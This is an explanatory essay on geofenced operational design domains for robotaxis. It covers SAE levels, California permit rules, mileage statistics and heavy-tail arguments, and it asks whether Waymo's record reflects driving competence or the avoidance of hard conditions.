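# Geofenced operational design domains and what robotaxi success shows about driving generalization

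## What an operational design domain is and how it is enforced

An operational design domain is the set of conditions that engineers have built an automated driving system to handle: the roads, places, speeds, weather and times of day. The term matters most for robotaxis, cars that carry paying passengers with nobody on board who is responsible for the driving. Engineers call this driverless operation, and companies also call it "rider-only" or "fully autonomous". Every robotaxi company picks a domain for its cars, but passengers usually see only the service area outlined on the app's map.

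These limits make a robotaxi's record hard to interpret. If a service carries people safely around a city for a year, its software may be good at driving, or its operator may be good at choosing where and when to drive. To distinguish between these explanations, it helps to know exactly what the limits are, who sets them, and how they are enforced while the car is moving.

### The definition, and the line between Level 4 and Level 5

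An operational design domain is the set of operating conditions under which a driving automation system "is specifically designed to function". This is the usual definition, and it comes from SAE International's engineering standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The conditions include restrictions on place, weather and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular kinds of traffic or road.

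J3016 also sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Through Level 2, a human drives, with or without help from the system. At Level 3, the system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, which is the level of robotaxis, nobody has to be ready. If something breaks or the car reaches the edge of its domain, the system must bring the car to a safe stop by itself.

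Level 5 is Level 4 without the restriction to a domain. A Level 5 system could drive anywhere in its region of the world, in all road conditions that a typically skilled human could reasonably manage. It might still pull over and wait out a white-out snowstorm, as a human would have to. SAE International sees a practical difference for people who cannot drive, because a Level 4 car can take them on only some of the trips a driver could make, while a Level 5 car could take them on all of them.

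A system at a lower level can be more capable than one at a higher level. Airport people movers have been Level 4 for decades because barriers keep everything else off their track, while a Level 3 system in mixed traffic and bad weather has to be far more capable. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it intended to build, not by measurement, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively verify it. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing about how well a Level 4 car drives unless they also know its domain.

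An outsider cannot always tell from a system's operational design domain why a limit exists. Suppose a system could drive on every road in the United States, but its maker geofenced it at the Canadian and Mexican borders. SAE International would classify it as Level 5 if the reason were legal or commercial, but as Level 4 if the software could not handle driving in Canada or Mexico. SAE's standard generally treats domain limits as reflecting what the technology can do, but a footnote adds that they may also reflect revenue potential and risk management.

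### What goes into a domain

To specify a domain, a company needs a list of the things that can vary on a road. BSI, Britain's national standards body, announced the first such taxonomy, PAS 1883, in August 2020 (BSI, 2020). It contributed to an international standard, ISO 34503 (ISO, *Road Vehicles*, 2023). BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025) now explains how to apply that standard.

ISO divides the attributes into scenery (fixed features), environmental conditions and dynamic elements (things that move). The right-hand column below gives examples for an invented robotaxi service.

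| Attribute | What it covers | Entry for an invented service |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery: zones | Areas with a boundary or special rules | One geofence around the city; no airport |
| Scenery: drivable area | Road type, geometry, lanes, signs, edges, surface | Paved city streets; no freeways |
| Scenery: junctions | Intersections and roundabouts | Both |
| Scenery: structures | Ordinary, special and temporary structures, such as buildings, tunnels and roadworks | Tunnels and marked roadworks; no railway crossings |
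| Environment: weather | Air temperature, wind, rain, snow | Rain below 8 mm an hour; no snowfall |
| Environment: particulates | Fog, smoke, dust | Fog only if visibility exceeds 200 m |
| Environment: illumination | Daylight, darkness, street lighting | Day and night |
| Environment: connectivity | Data links | Mobile data coverage required |
| Dynamic: traffic agents | Other road users | Cars, trucks, cyclists, pedestrians |
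| Dynamic: the vehicle itself | Its own motion | Up to 45 mph; up to 30 mph in rain |

Some entries include a condition, some exclude one, and some depend on another attribute, like the lower speed in rain. ISO also calls for objective boundaries. "No heavy rain" is a poor entry because two engineers could disagree about whether the rain on a given afternoon is heavy.

*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) defines an operational design domain mathematically. Take attributes $A_1, \dots, A_n$, each with a set of possible values $D_1, \dots, D_n$. The product $D_1 \times \dots \times D_n$ contains every possible combination of conditions. A system's operational design domain is a subset of that product, specified by a finite list of statements that each constrain an attribute. Shakeri's toy system may drive on motorways, with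 no pedestrians present, at up to 60 km/h. If there are three road types and pedestrians are either present or absent, there are six combinations, ignoring speed, and only one falls within the domain.

A car is therefore outside its domain as soon as a single statement becomes false. Each attribute's value depends on the time and place, so the same street can be inside the domain at noon and outside it at three, when it starts to snow. A geofence, the geographic boundary that software enforces through the car's map and routing, sets only the geographic part of the domain.

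Shakeri complains that the standards bodies have mislabelled their work, since the attributes describe the world and not any particular system. This seems right, because the list is the same for every company, and only a company's entries give any information about what it has built.

### Four limits that look alike from outside

"Where the robotaxis can drive" may refer to the operational design domain, meaning the conditions the engineers designed for. It may also refer to the permitted area, where a regulator allows driverless operation, or the service area, where passengers can book a driverless ride. The service area is often smaller than the permitted area, and on any given day the operator may close part of it because of a storm, a parade or a burst water main.

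A robotaxi company might have software that handles freeways and a permit that covers a whole county, but serve only the city centre because it has 200 cars and one depot. If it stops taking bookings for two hours during a thunderstorm, someone who opens the app downtown will find no cars because of the weather, and someone in a suburb will find none because the company chose not to serve that area. Neither can tell the reason from the app, or learn how the software would have handled those roads.

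It is also possible to overestimate how much of an area the cars drive in. A permit for a whole county does not mean that the company has driven much of it, and a service area can contain streets that the routing software never uses.

ISO adds two terms that describe actual conditions rather than anyone's decision. The target operational domain is the set of conditions in the place where the system will operate. The current operational domain is the set of conditions around the car at this moment. In practice, no written domain will cover everything in a real city, so ISO wants an objective boundary between what the domain covers and what it doesn't, and a fallback for when the car crosses that boundary. A more carefully drawn geofence would not remove this problem, because a street well inside it can still flood.

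### How the limits take hold

Much of the enforcement happens before the car moves. SAE International separates the driving task (steering, braking, watching the road, planning manoeuvres) from strategic choices about whether, when and where to travel. In a robotaxi fleet, software can make many of those choices, and the simplest way to keep a car within its operational design domain is to plan only trips that stay inside it.

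The map stores the road network as short segments, and engineers can mark any segment or turn as closed to driverless cars, such as a freeway ramp or an awkward left turn across fast traffic. The routing software searches only the remaining roads and turns, so a ride may take a few minutes longer than it would with a human driver. If the software finds no route, the app declines the trip. Because the car never attempts an excluded turn, it can't fail there, and the turn won't appear in crash reports or intervention logs.

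The next control is dispatch, which SAE International uses to mean engaging the automated system and putting a car into service. Managing a driverless fleet also includes checking that each car is ready and authorizing each trip and its route. Weather limits fit naturally at this stage, since an operator that sees a storm coming can keep cars at the depot, remove low-lying streets from the map, lower the top speed, or stop taking bookings.

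Under California's rules, emergency officials can also close an area at short notice by sending a company an emergency geofencing message. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that cars must stay out while the incident lasts.

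Once the car is on the road, the system has to notice for itself when conditions have moved outside the domain. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, treat such exits as inevitable in open traffic, and they break the response into claims that a developer has to support with evidence. Their example is an automated truck that may use motorways and slip roads but may not drive in heavy snow:

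1. The system correctly classifies the conditions around it, such as the road type and the amount of snow.
2. It compares those conditions with the permitted ones and recognises that the truck has left its domain.
3. That recognition actually triggers a manoeuvre that brings the truck to a safe stop.

If the system misses the snow at the first step, the later steps can't correct the error, and the truck keeps driving in weather it wasn't designed for, without an alarm. Loba and colleagues suggest that developers track how often the system fails to detect snowfall and how often a triggered manoeuvre ends in a safe stop. If the detection rate is too low, the developer may have to fit different sensors or narrow the domain.

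This makes some limits much easier to enforce than others. A car needs to know its position to respect a geofence, but to respect a limit on snow, fog or standing water, it has to perceive conditions that may be degrading its perception. SAE International also does not treat every brief change in conditions as an exit from the domain. The system determines when a change calls for a fallback. In SAE's example, a Level 3 highway system that needs visible lane lines may continue through a short stretch where they have faded, using its map or following the car ahead. It should ask the human to take over only if the lines stay hidden for longer.

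A Level 4 system cannot rely on a human to take over, so it performs the fallback itself and brings the car to a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The car might pull onto the shoulder, switch on its hazard lights and call for help. It might also drive itself back to the depot or stop in its lane. During the manoeuvre it may travel outside its domain for a while, perhaps at reduced speed. If a failure has disabled the automated system altogether, a separate vehicle function stops the car wherever it is, but J3016 does not count this as a minimal risk condition.

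"Minimal" is relative to the alternatives at that moment. A car stopped in a traffic lane can still block an ambulance or get hit from behind.

A car that has stopped may be able to continue its trip with help from a person elsewhere. Remote assistance means information or advice from someone outside the car when the system meets a situation it cannot manage. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for an object that looks too large to drive over. The assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed. The system still does all the steering and braking. If the remote person did these, it would be remote driving, which J3016 does not count as automation. In another example, the car meets unannounced roadworks and needs someone to supply a path around them. SAE International places those roadworks within the car's domain, so a car may need help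 even inside its domain.

### What California requires a company to declare

California rewrote its rules in April 2026, and they give a good idea of what a regulator gets to see. Under California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company that wants to deploy cars must submit the following to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the state's licensing agency:

- the operational design domain, with a certification that the cars are designed to be incapable of driving autonomously outside it;
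- the common or restricted conditions in which the cars cannot operate, or cannot operate reliably, including weather, traffic, road features and geofences;
- an account of how the system recognises weather bad enough to require a safe stop;
- a description of what the system does when it finds itself outside the domain or in one of the listed conditions;
- proof that it has given local authorities the domain, a list of every public road the cars will use there, the start date, and the days and hours of operation.

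For ordinary cars, the company must also have completed at least 50,000 autonomous test miles throughout the intended domain, and must describe its safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe.

A permit covers the domain the company declared. The company needs new approval to add a type of road or a geographic area, raise the top speed by more than 15 mph, change the days or hours of operation, or drop one of its listed restrictions. Most such amendments for ordinary cars require another 25,000 test miles. The California DMV can also shrink a domain by area, road type or weather without revoking the permit, and can require a company to put a human back in the car.

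These declarations are less informative about the cars' competence than they look. The restricted-conditions entry covers both conditions that the company has locked the cars out of and conditions in which they are unreliable, so it can mix the company's choices with the cars' weaknesses. And because the law requires the lock at the boundary, the fact that a car stays inside it is not evidence that the car would drive badly outside.

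### Competence or avoidance

Driving has a long tail of situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter, such as a mattress on the road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. No developer can collect examples of every kind, so a good driving system has to generalize, meaning it performs well in situations that differ from those it was trained and tested on.

Generalizing gets harder under distribution shift, a change in the mix of situations between where developers built a system and where people use it. If a company moves its cars from a dry city to a snowy one, the shift includes not only the snow but also different signs, road layouts and local driving habits. A well-chosen domain keeps this shift small. It also excludes some of the long tail of rare situations, though never all of it, since a mattress can fall off a truck on any street.

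Robotaxi success inside such a domain can be interpreted in three main ways. On the competence reading, the systems could already drive well in more places and conditions, and the limits reflect caution, law and logistics. On the local adaptation reading, their skills partly carry over, but each new place or condition needs its own data, mapping and fixes. On the avoidance reading, the success depends on keeping the cars away from situations they cannot handle.

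All three readings are compatible with a spotless record inside a fixed boundary, but they predict different results when a company moves the boundary. If the competence reading is right, the cars should drive well in a new city or on a new type of road with little extra preparation. If the local adaptation reading is right, each move should require a period of new data and repairs, perhaps a shorter one as the company gains experience. If avoidance explains the record, new failures should appear soon after the move, of the kinds that the old boundary had kept out.

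## What driving inside a chosen domain can prove about driving outside it

When a company decides to move its boundary, all of its driverless miles come from inside the old one. How much those miles can show about driving outside it depends partly on arithmetic, which limits what even a spotless record could show.

### Risk inside and risk outside

Suppose people do a share $w$ of their driving in places and conditions that belong to a robotaxi's domain, and the remaining $1-w$ elsewhere. Let $r_{\text{in}}$ be the system's crash risk per mile inside the domain and $r_{\text{out}}$ the risk it would have outside. If the system took over all of this driving, its overall risk would be

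$$R = w\,r_{\text{in}} + (1-w)\,r_{\text{out}}$$

Each driverless mile improves the estimate of $r_{\text{in}}$ but doesn't measure $r_{\text{out}}$, because the company doesn't run driverless cars outside the domain. A billion crash-free miles inside it would be consistent with any value of $r_{\text{out}}$, from zero to a crash on every mile. Anyone who thinks $r_{\text{out}}$ is small needs another reason, such as supervised tests outside the domain, simulation, or an argument that both kinds of driving require the same skills.

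The unknown risk outside the domain matters most when the domain is small. This example expresses risk as a multiple of human risk and assumes for now that people are equally safe everywhere. If a system has 0.2 times human risk inside its domain, and the domain covers 90% of miles, the system is safer than people overall as long as $0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times r_{\text{out}} < 1$, which means an outside risk below 8.2 times human risk. If the domain covers 10% of miles, the limit falls to $(1 - 0.02)/0.9$, or about 1.09 times human risk, so a system with the same record inside the domain has to drive about as safely outside it as a person does.

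Human drivers face more risk in some places than in others. If the excluded 10% of miles are twice as dangerous for them as the rest, the system in the 90% case has to stay below 4.6 times the human risk on those miles, rather than 8.2 times.

Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, judges whether its system is ready in a particular configuration, for a specific operational design domain and at a given scale of mileage, according to its chief safety officer's *Written Testimony* to the US Senate (Peña, 2026). That judgment is a claim about $r_{\text{in}}$. Waymo makes no formal claim about the second term when it opens a service, so it is a mistake to later quote the result as if it were $R$.

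*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise condition under which data from one mix of situations carry over to another. The paper studies software agents, but the condition also applies to cars. Testers may sample situations in different proportions from those of real use if they weight each failure by $P/Q$, where $P$ is how often the situation comes up in use and $Q$ is how often it came up in testing. If snow covers 5% of the miles in use and 1% in testing, each failure in snow counts five times. The testers must know the ratio, and it must have an upper limit. A situation outside the domain never occurs in the driverless data, so $Q$ is zero, the ratio has no limit, and there are no failures to weight.

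Li and colleagues suggest including some of the target distribution in the tests. For example, a company could draw a tenth of its test miles at random from all the driving it hopes to do. The ratio of a situation's frequency in that driving to its frequency in the tests would then never exceed ten. The company could do this with a human behind the wheel, but not in driverless service, which is confined to the geofence.

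### How many clean miles are enough

Even inside the domain, proof takes a lot of driving. If the chance of a death in any one mile is $F$, the chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $(1-F)^n$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below $F$, a company has to drive until a run that lucky would have had only a 5% chance at rate $F$:

$$(1-F)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-F)} \approx \frac{3}{F}$$

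In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers, and concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. If one death occurred along the way, the same method would require about 435 million miles. Estimating a death rate close to the human one to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths across 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars some 400 years.

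Fleets have since grown far beyond a hundred cars. Waymo had driven 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025 (Chowdhry, 2026, *Waymo*), and Waymo's *From the road* (2026) covers more than 220 million through March. The difference suggests about 4 million miles a week, perhaps slightly less because the later count added Atlanta. At that rate, driving 275 million miles takes about 16 months.

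The assumptions behind the formula have held up less well than the fleet estimate. Kalra and Paddock used the national death rate because they had in mind cars that could drive anywhere, and they point out that a more limited system needs a different human benchmark. If people die half as often per mile on the streets a robotaxi serves, the required distance doubles to about 550 million miles. The formula also assumes that the system doesn't change and that every mile carries the same risk. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, warn that developers may change the software partway through a test campaign, drive mostly "easy" miles, or miss the risky parts of the domain, none of which would show in the mileage total.

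### Rare events that add up

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, has a more basic objection to counting miles. In a NASA workshop talk, *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), he asked his audience to imagine two systems that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. The first has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. The second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. Both systems drive a billion test miles, and engineers then fix every kind of surprise that occurred.

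| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds seen | Practically all, about ten times each | About 1,000, nearly all once |
| After the fixes | One surprise per 22 billion miles, on average | One surprise per 1.01 million miles |

The first team has finished its repairs, while the second has made a thousand and improved its car by 1%. The second team faces what Koopman calls a heavy tail, where there are so many kinds of rare event that fixing the observed ones barely reduces the total. His *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that simply driving, failing and fixing may never make such a system acceptably safe, and that the car also needs to recognise when it is facing something new.

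A count of crashes can't distinguish the two systems, since both had about 1,000 surprises. A log of what kind each one was can. The tool is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and which biologists can use to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a new species. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once, $N_1$, by the number of observations, $n$:

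$$\text{chance that the next observation is of a new kind} \approx \frac{N_1}{n}$$

This works because the next observation is in nearly the same position as one removed at random from the log, and the chance that the removed observation's kind appears nowhere else in the log is $N_1/n$. In Koopman's second case, about 990 kinds appear exactly once in a billion miles, so the estimate is a new kind every 1.01 million miles, which is correct. In his first case, almost certainly no kind would appear exactly once. A robotaxi company could make this calculation from its own logs, but outsiders could not because they mostly see totals.

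Li and colleagues turned the estimate into an upper limit that a tester can check after every trial, stopping once it is low enough. They tried it on recorded sessions of AI coding agents, whose failures they sorted into 538 kinds. It took 3,045 sessions on average to establish that the next session had less than a 10% chance of showing a new kind of failure. A robotaxi company would want a far smaller chance and would need correspondingly more data.

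Their guarantee also requires a fixed mix of situations. While the mix stays fixed, the chance of meeting something new can only fall as the log grows. Li and colleagues observe that if that chance could change arbitrarily from one draw to the next, past draws would be useless for predicting the next one. Moving to a new city or a new kind of weather is a less extreme change, but the chance of a new kind of failure can still jump by an amount the old log doesn't show.

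The answer also depends on how situations are grouped into kinds. Koopman's essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026) compares a pedestrian resting a hand on a stop-sign post with a road worker holding a stop sign on a pole. A car should wait for the pedestrian to cross and then go, but it should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign. An engineer who files both under "stop sign with person" will overestimate what the log covers. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses a stricter test of coverage, counting a situation as uncovered if it has fewer examples than a chosen minimum, even if it has some. By that measure, encountering one flooded underpass would probably not be enough to cover flooding.

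The weak point in Koopman's second case is its assumption that each repair removes exactly one kind of surprise. If each repair also removed 49 related kinds through generalization, a thousand repairs could remove half of the 100,000 kinds, and the car would go two million miles between surprises instead of one million.

The online essay *What's Hard About Long Tails?* defends the pessimistic assumption, arguing that the world has so many dimensions, and so many ways for unusual things to coincide, that patching one problem won't fix the others. It also considers the reply that real tails end somewhere, since an insurer can't lose more than the value of every building it covers. That reply limits how bad one event can be but not the number of different events, which is what troubles Koopman.

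Koopman doubts that repairs even reliably fix the problem they target, and cites a *Wired* report from March 2026 about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo agrees that nobody can find every edge case on the road, but it differs from Koopman on how many of them one lesson covers. The company uses simulated traffic that reacts to its car to create rare events in advance, and a vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, to interpret scenes far outside the usual training data.

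### More miles also bring more surprises

In 2016, Waymo was gaining 10,000 to 15,000 miles of real-world driving a week (Waymo, 2016). At that rate, it would meet an event that happens once in 10 million miles about once every 13 to 19 years. At 1 million miles a week, it would meet one every 10 weeks on average, and at 4 million, every two and a half weeks. A fleet can therefore meet rare events more often just by driving more, even if the car is no worse and the boundary of its domain hasn't moved.

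Companies tend to add cars and cities at the same time, so a failure that makes the news a month after a launch may come from the larger fleet or the new city. Dividing failures by miles helps separate the two, as does asking whether the failure depends on something the old domain lacked. A car that drives into deep water in a newly served rainy city probably met a new condition. But a car could block a fire engine in any city, so engineers should check whether that has also started happening in the old ones.

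Fleet size can also cause failures that no single car would have. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, well inside Waymo's domain. The cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they asked remote staff to confirm. Brooks (2026) recounts Waymo's explanation in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, the requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked intersections. Waymo had adopted the confirmation step early in its deployment and said it was adapting the step to the fleet's current size.

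In Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman points out that if 98% of a 1,000-car fleet copes with a blackout, 20 cars are still in trouble at once. Human drivers make mistakes more or less independently, while cars running the same software can all make the same one. A crash rate per mile, however low, doesn't measure this risk of many cars failing together.

### Ability and reliability

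A system may be able to drive in snow but still make mistakes often. Suppose a company films 100 five-mile trips through a snowstorm without a crash. The car has some ability to drive in snow. But by the formula for crash-free miles, those 500 miles establish, with 95% confidence, only that it crashes less than once every 167 miles. Human drivers have a reported crash about once every 526,000 miles, according to the national figures that Kalra and Paddock used.

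Andrej Karpathy, who once led Tesla's work on self-driving AI, calls getting from a demonstration to a product a "march of nines". *Self-driving cars aren’t nearly a solved problem* quotes him as saying that each nine takes a constant amount of work, so going from 99% to 99.9% takes about as much work as going from 90% to 99%. A good video therefore comes early in the process, and the company may have years of work left.

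A company may exclude a condition from its domain because its cars can't handle it, or only because they haven't yet been shown to handle it reliably enough. In August 2026 Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that its intended domain covers all types of road suitable for ride-hailing and delivery, all speed limits, and all rain and fog. The company will not "at this time" allow driverless operation when there is widespread snow or ice on the road. That exclusion is consistent with a car that slides off the road in snow, but also with one that drives well in snow and hasn't yet driven enough in it.

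### Who holds which reading

The plainest argument for the competence reading comes from a neurosurgeon's *New York Times* op-ed, cited in Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers*. The neurosurgeon compares robotaxis to a medical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment works too well to withhold, and concludes that robotaxis must expand quickly. Schneier remarks that the piece reads as if Waymo had paid for it. A trial that ends early justifies treating more patients like the ones in it, so the op-ed makes a good case for putting more robotaxis on the streets they already serve, but a much weaker one for introducing them in a snowbound town.

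Waymo's public statements tend to emphasize its system's competence. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) presents an advanced AI system that already operates safely at scale. Peña's testimony gives a reason the service territory might lag behind what the system can do. Every expansion of the territory, like every software update and fleet increase, goes through twelve kinds of evaluation, a steering committee and a board that includes one of the chief executives.

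According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's competitors Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing single neural networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands and, they say, reason much as people do. Some rivals also consider high-definition maps unnecessary. If these rivals are right, a new city should need little preparation. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, replied that such systems had not met the company's safety bar at its scale. Axios notes that a high bar, built on years of road data, is also Waymo's main competitive advantage, and that better AI could still prove there is a faster route to self-driving.

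Waymo's description of its engineering sounds closer to local adaptation. The company uses detailed maps to get a head start on validating each service. It finds weak spots in millions of miles of driving each week, retrains its models and checks the result. It also says that improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone is a "false summit", because driverless operation reveals situations that human supervisors handle without noticing. If so, a system will still need some work after it starts driving in a new place.

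Koopman's list of local knowledge that drivers need supports the same conclusion. It includes the chairs people put out to reserve parking spaces, the chaos near schools on the first day of term, and the "Pittsburgh Left", in which the first driver turning left goes ahead of oncoming traffic when the light changes.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, makes the clearest case that robotaxis succeed by avoiding hard conditions. A reader's comment on his newsletter quotes him as writing that Waymo runs in "a few extremely well-mapped cities with mostly very good weather" and, to his knowledge, had never been tested in bad weather. His description is now partly out of date, because Waymo's stated domain includes all rain and fog, though it still excludes widespread snow and ice.

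Koopman makes an avoidance argument that doesn't depend on weather. He says the cars also avoid hard decisions by handing them to remote staff, which makes current robotaxis "a computer+human driver hybrid". He argues that without those people, the technology isn't viable for general use outside very tight operational limits. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, agrees and reports a belief that the cars need help every few miles, although the companies don't publish the figure. If Koopman and Brooks are right, $r_{\text{in}}$ measures the software and the remote staff together. Moving to harder streets would then require more staff as well as better software.

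### What each reading predicts

If the competence reading is right, $r_{\text{out}}$ in the risk equation is close to $r_{\text{in}}$ from the first day. If the local adaptation reading is right, $r_{\text{out}}$ starts higher and falls as the company collects data and fixes problems. If the avoidance reading is right, $r_{\text{out}}$ starts high and stays high, because the new area has its own heavy tail.

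| | Competence | Local adaptation | Avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Set by permits, cars and depots; an unusual city takes no longer than a familiar one | Set by how different the new place is; quicker with practice | Quick among similar places, then a stall at unfamiliar roads or weather |
| Early failures | No more per mile than in the old area | More per mile at first, many tied to local features, then fewer | More per mile, of kinds the old boundary kept out, and still recurring after repairs |
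| Restrictions | Lifted as approvals arrive | Lifted one by one, after work on each condition | Kept, or restored after failures |

The pace of expansion is probably the weakest of these tests. Karpathy thinks that Waymo has few cars because they aren't economical, which would slow expansion even if the cars drove superbly. A company can also start with the easy cities, which would make its early expansion look like competence even if its cars couldn't handle harder ones. Early failures are stronger evidence, but supervised testing before a launch should catch many of them out of public view. How a company handles a restriction after something goes wrong is better evidence, at least if the company gives its reasons.

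Brooks has dated his predictions, which makes them easier to check. In 2018 he predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. In January 2026 he counted five cities for Waymo, with five more promised that year, and thought the company was unlikely to then quintuple its total in 2027. His forecast that no service would let riders freely choose pickup and drop-off points before 2032 has already fared badly. By January 2025 he conceded that Waymo had something in San Francisco that looked and felt like such a service, though with people helping remotely.

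Koopman has moved his forecasts later. In *Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), he told a House committee that the technology would easily need 5 years to mature, or perhaps 25. In his 2026 essay, he wrote that catching enough edge cases to make the remaining risk acceptable was "easily a decade away", if anyone could do it at all.

### Human drivers stay home too

A natural objection to the avoidance reading is that people also avoid snowstorms and roads they don't know, yet nobody concludes that they can't drive. Under SAE International's definition, even a Level 5 car may stop and wait for a white-out to clear.

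The reply has some force. Excluding a rare storm weakens a robotaxi service's claim to drive well very little, because the risk equation weights conditions by the miles people actually drive. If almost everyone stays home in a blizzard, blizzards get almost no weight. Suppose a domain leaves out only the worst 1% of miles. A system with 0.2 times human risk on the rest could have up to 80 times human risk on that 1% and still match people overall.

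In an ordinary winter, though, people in a northern city drive on snowy roads for weeks, and all those miles count in a comparison with robotaxis. Brooks points out that a city that relies on robotaxis would face a "logistical nightmare" if they had to stop in weather that human-driven services could handle. He remembers Cruise, General Motors' defunct robotaxi company, shutting down at any hint of fog in San Francisco, where fog is common. The comparison is worse for robotaxis on unfamiliar roads, which most people drive without any preparation, though some dislike it, and which a geofenced robotaxi doesn't drive at all.

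People can also carry on when they fail to avoid a difficult situation. A driver caught by snow halfway home will usually slow down and get there. Koopman describes seeing a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road. He slowed because something looked odd, then realised that the dog was on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash too thin to see. A driver who went between them would have dragged the leash, the dog and perhaps the owner down the road. Tech Brew (2026) says that even a newly licensed teenager still has an advantage over a driverless car on edge cases. Its example, from Ed Olson, chief executive of the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, is someone walking down the street with a disco ball.

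Teenagers can handle unfamiliar driving conditions but still crash often, so that ability alone doesn't make a driver safe. The dispute here, though, is about whether robotaxis have it. People who avoid driving in snow have usually shown that they can get through some of it. A robotaxi that has never driven in snow without a supervisor hasn't shown that it can, and keeping it out of snow shows only that its operator is careful.

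### From driving to AI in general

Several writers treat driving as a test of deep learning in general. In *Face it, self-driving cars still haven’t earned their stripes*, Marcus argues that edge cases confound machine learning, and that without new methods the same problem will affect automated doctors, automated psychiatrists, virtual assistants and home robots. Marcus says these applications could be harder than driving, because more complicated fields tend to have more unexpected outliers.

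Sullivan (2026), in *As AI enteres the real world*, predicts that AI will hit a plateau as it moves into the physical world. He starts from Waymo's recall of about 4,000 cars after some of them drove into freeway construction zones, a failure he finds ridiculous because roadworks are common. If the long tail means situations that are rare on the road, this is an awkward example of it. Koopman's definition would still include it, since he counts anything under-represented in the training data as an edge case, however ordinary it is to people. But on that definition, some edge cases are gaps that a developer could have filled, and these are poor evidence of a permanent limit.

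Self-driving has lengthened Karpathy's estimate of how long AI will take to arrive in other fields, but he limits the comparison to work where mistakes are dangerous, and exempts casual programming with AI. That exemption matters because a programmer can discard a bad attempt and ask again. An automated judge had marked 1,033 of the 5,001 coding sessions that Li and colleagues used, about one in five, as possible failures. A taxi that failed on one trip in five would lose its permit, but a coding agent with that record can still be useful.

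## The first launches and what they left out, 2017 to 2024

In November 2017, Waymo began running minivans with nobody in the driver's seat on public roads in Chandler, Arizona, a suburb of Phoenix. The cars had to stay inside a geofence. Korosec (2017) reported in *Google’s Waymo Is Launching a Driverless Ride-Hailing Service* that it would eventually cover about 600 square miles. By the end of 2024, Waymo was also running driverless services in San Francisco and Los Angeles, and Baidu was running one in Wuhan, China. Cruise had also opened one in San Francisco but had since lost it.

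The first robotaxi services all started by leaving out many roads, hours or kinds of weather. The companies had to declare some of these exclusions to regulators, and passengers noticed others. These records give a fairly good picture of what each company avoided at first and when it stopped.

### Why Phoenix came first

Waymo's passengers in Chandler initially rode with a test driver. In the summer of 2019, the company began picking up a few hundred selected customers in cars without one, according to Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020). Waymo opened driverless rides to the public on 8 October 2020 (Waymo, 2020).

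The driverless service covered about 50 square miles of Chandler, Tempe and Mesa, half of Waymo's operating area around Phoenix, according to The Robot Report. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) gives the other conditions. The cars ran day and night on roads with speed limits up to 45 mph, which ruled out freeways, and did not run driverless in heavy rain or dust storms. They also avoided shared turn lanes, the centre lanes that traffic in both directions uses for left turns. KRDO, a Colorado television station, reported that a car might make three right turns instead of one left.

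Very little of Waymo's early driving in Phoenix was driverless. Schwall and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, count 65,000 driverless miles from January 2019 to September 2020, compared with 6.1 million miles with a trained operator in 2019 alone. In 2020, before the public launch, only 5% to 10% of rides were driverless. Dating the driverless record from 2017 therefore makes it look about three years longer than it is.

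The Phoenix suburbs were a convenient place to begin. They get about nine inches of rain a year and have 33 days with any precipitation, according to Leftlane News' *Waymo heads to Florida for heavy rain testing* (2019), while Miami gets nearly 62 inches. Chandler's mayor supported the tests. Arizona law was also easier, with no equivalent of California's permit for driverless testing. California did not issue its first such permit until October 2018.

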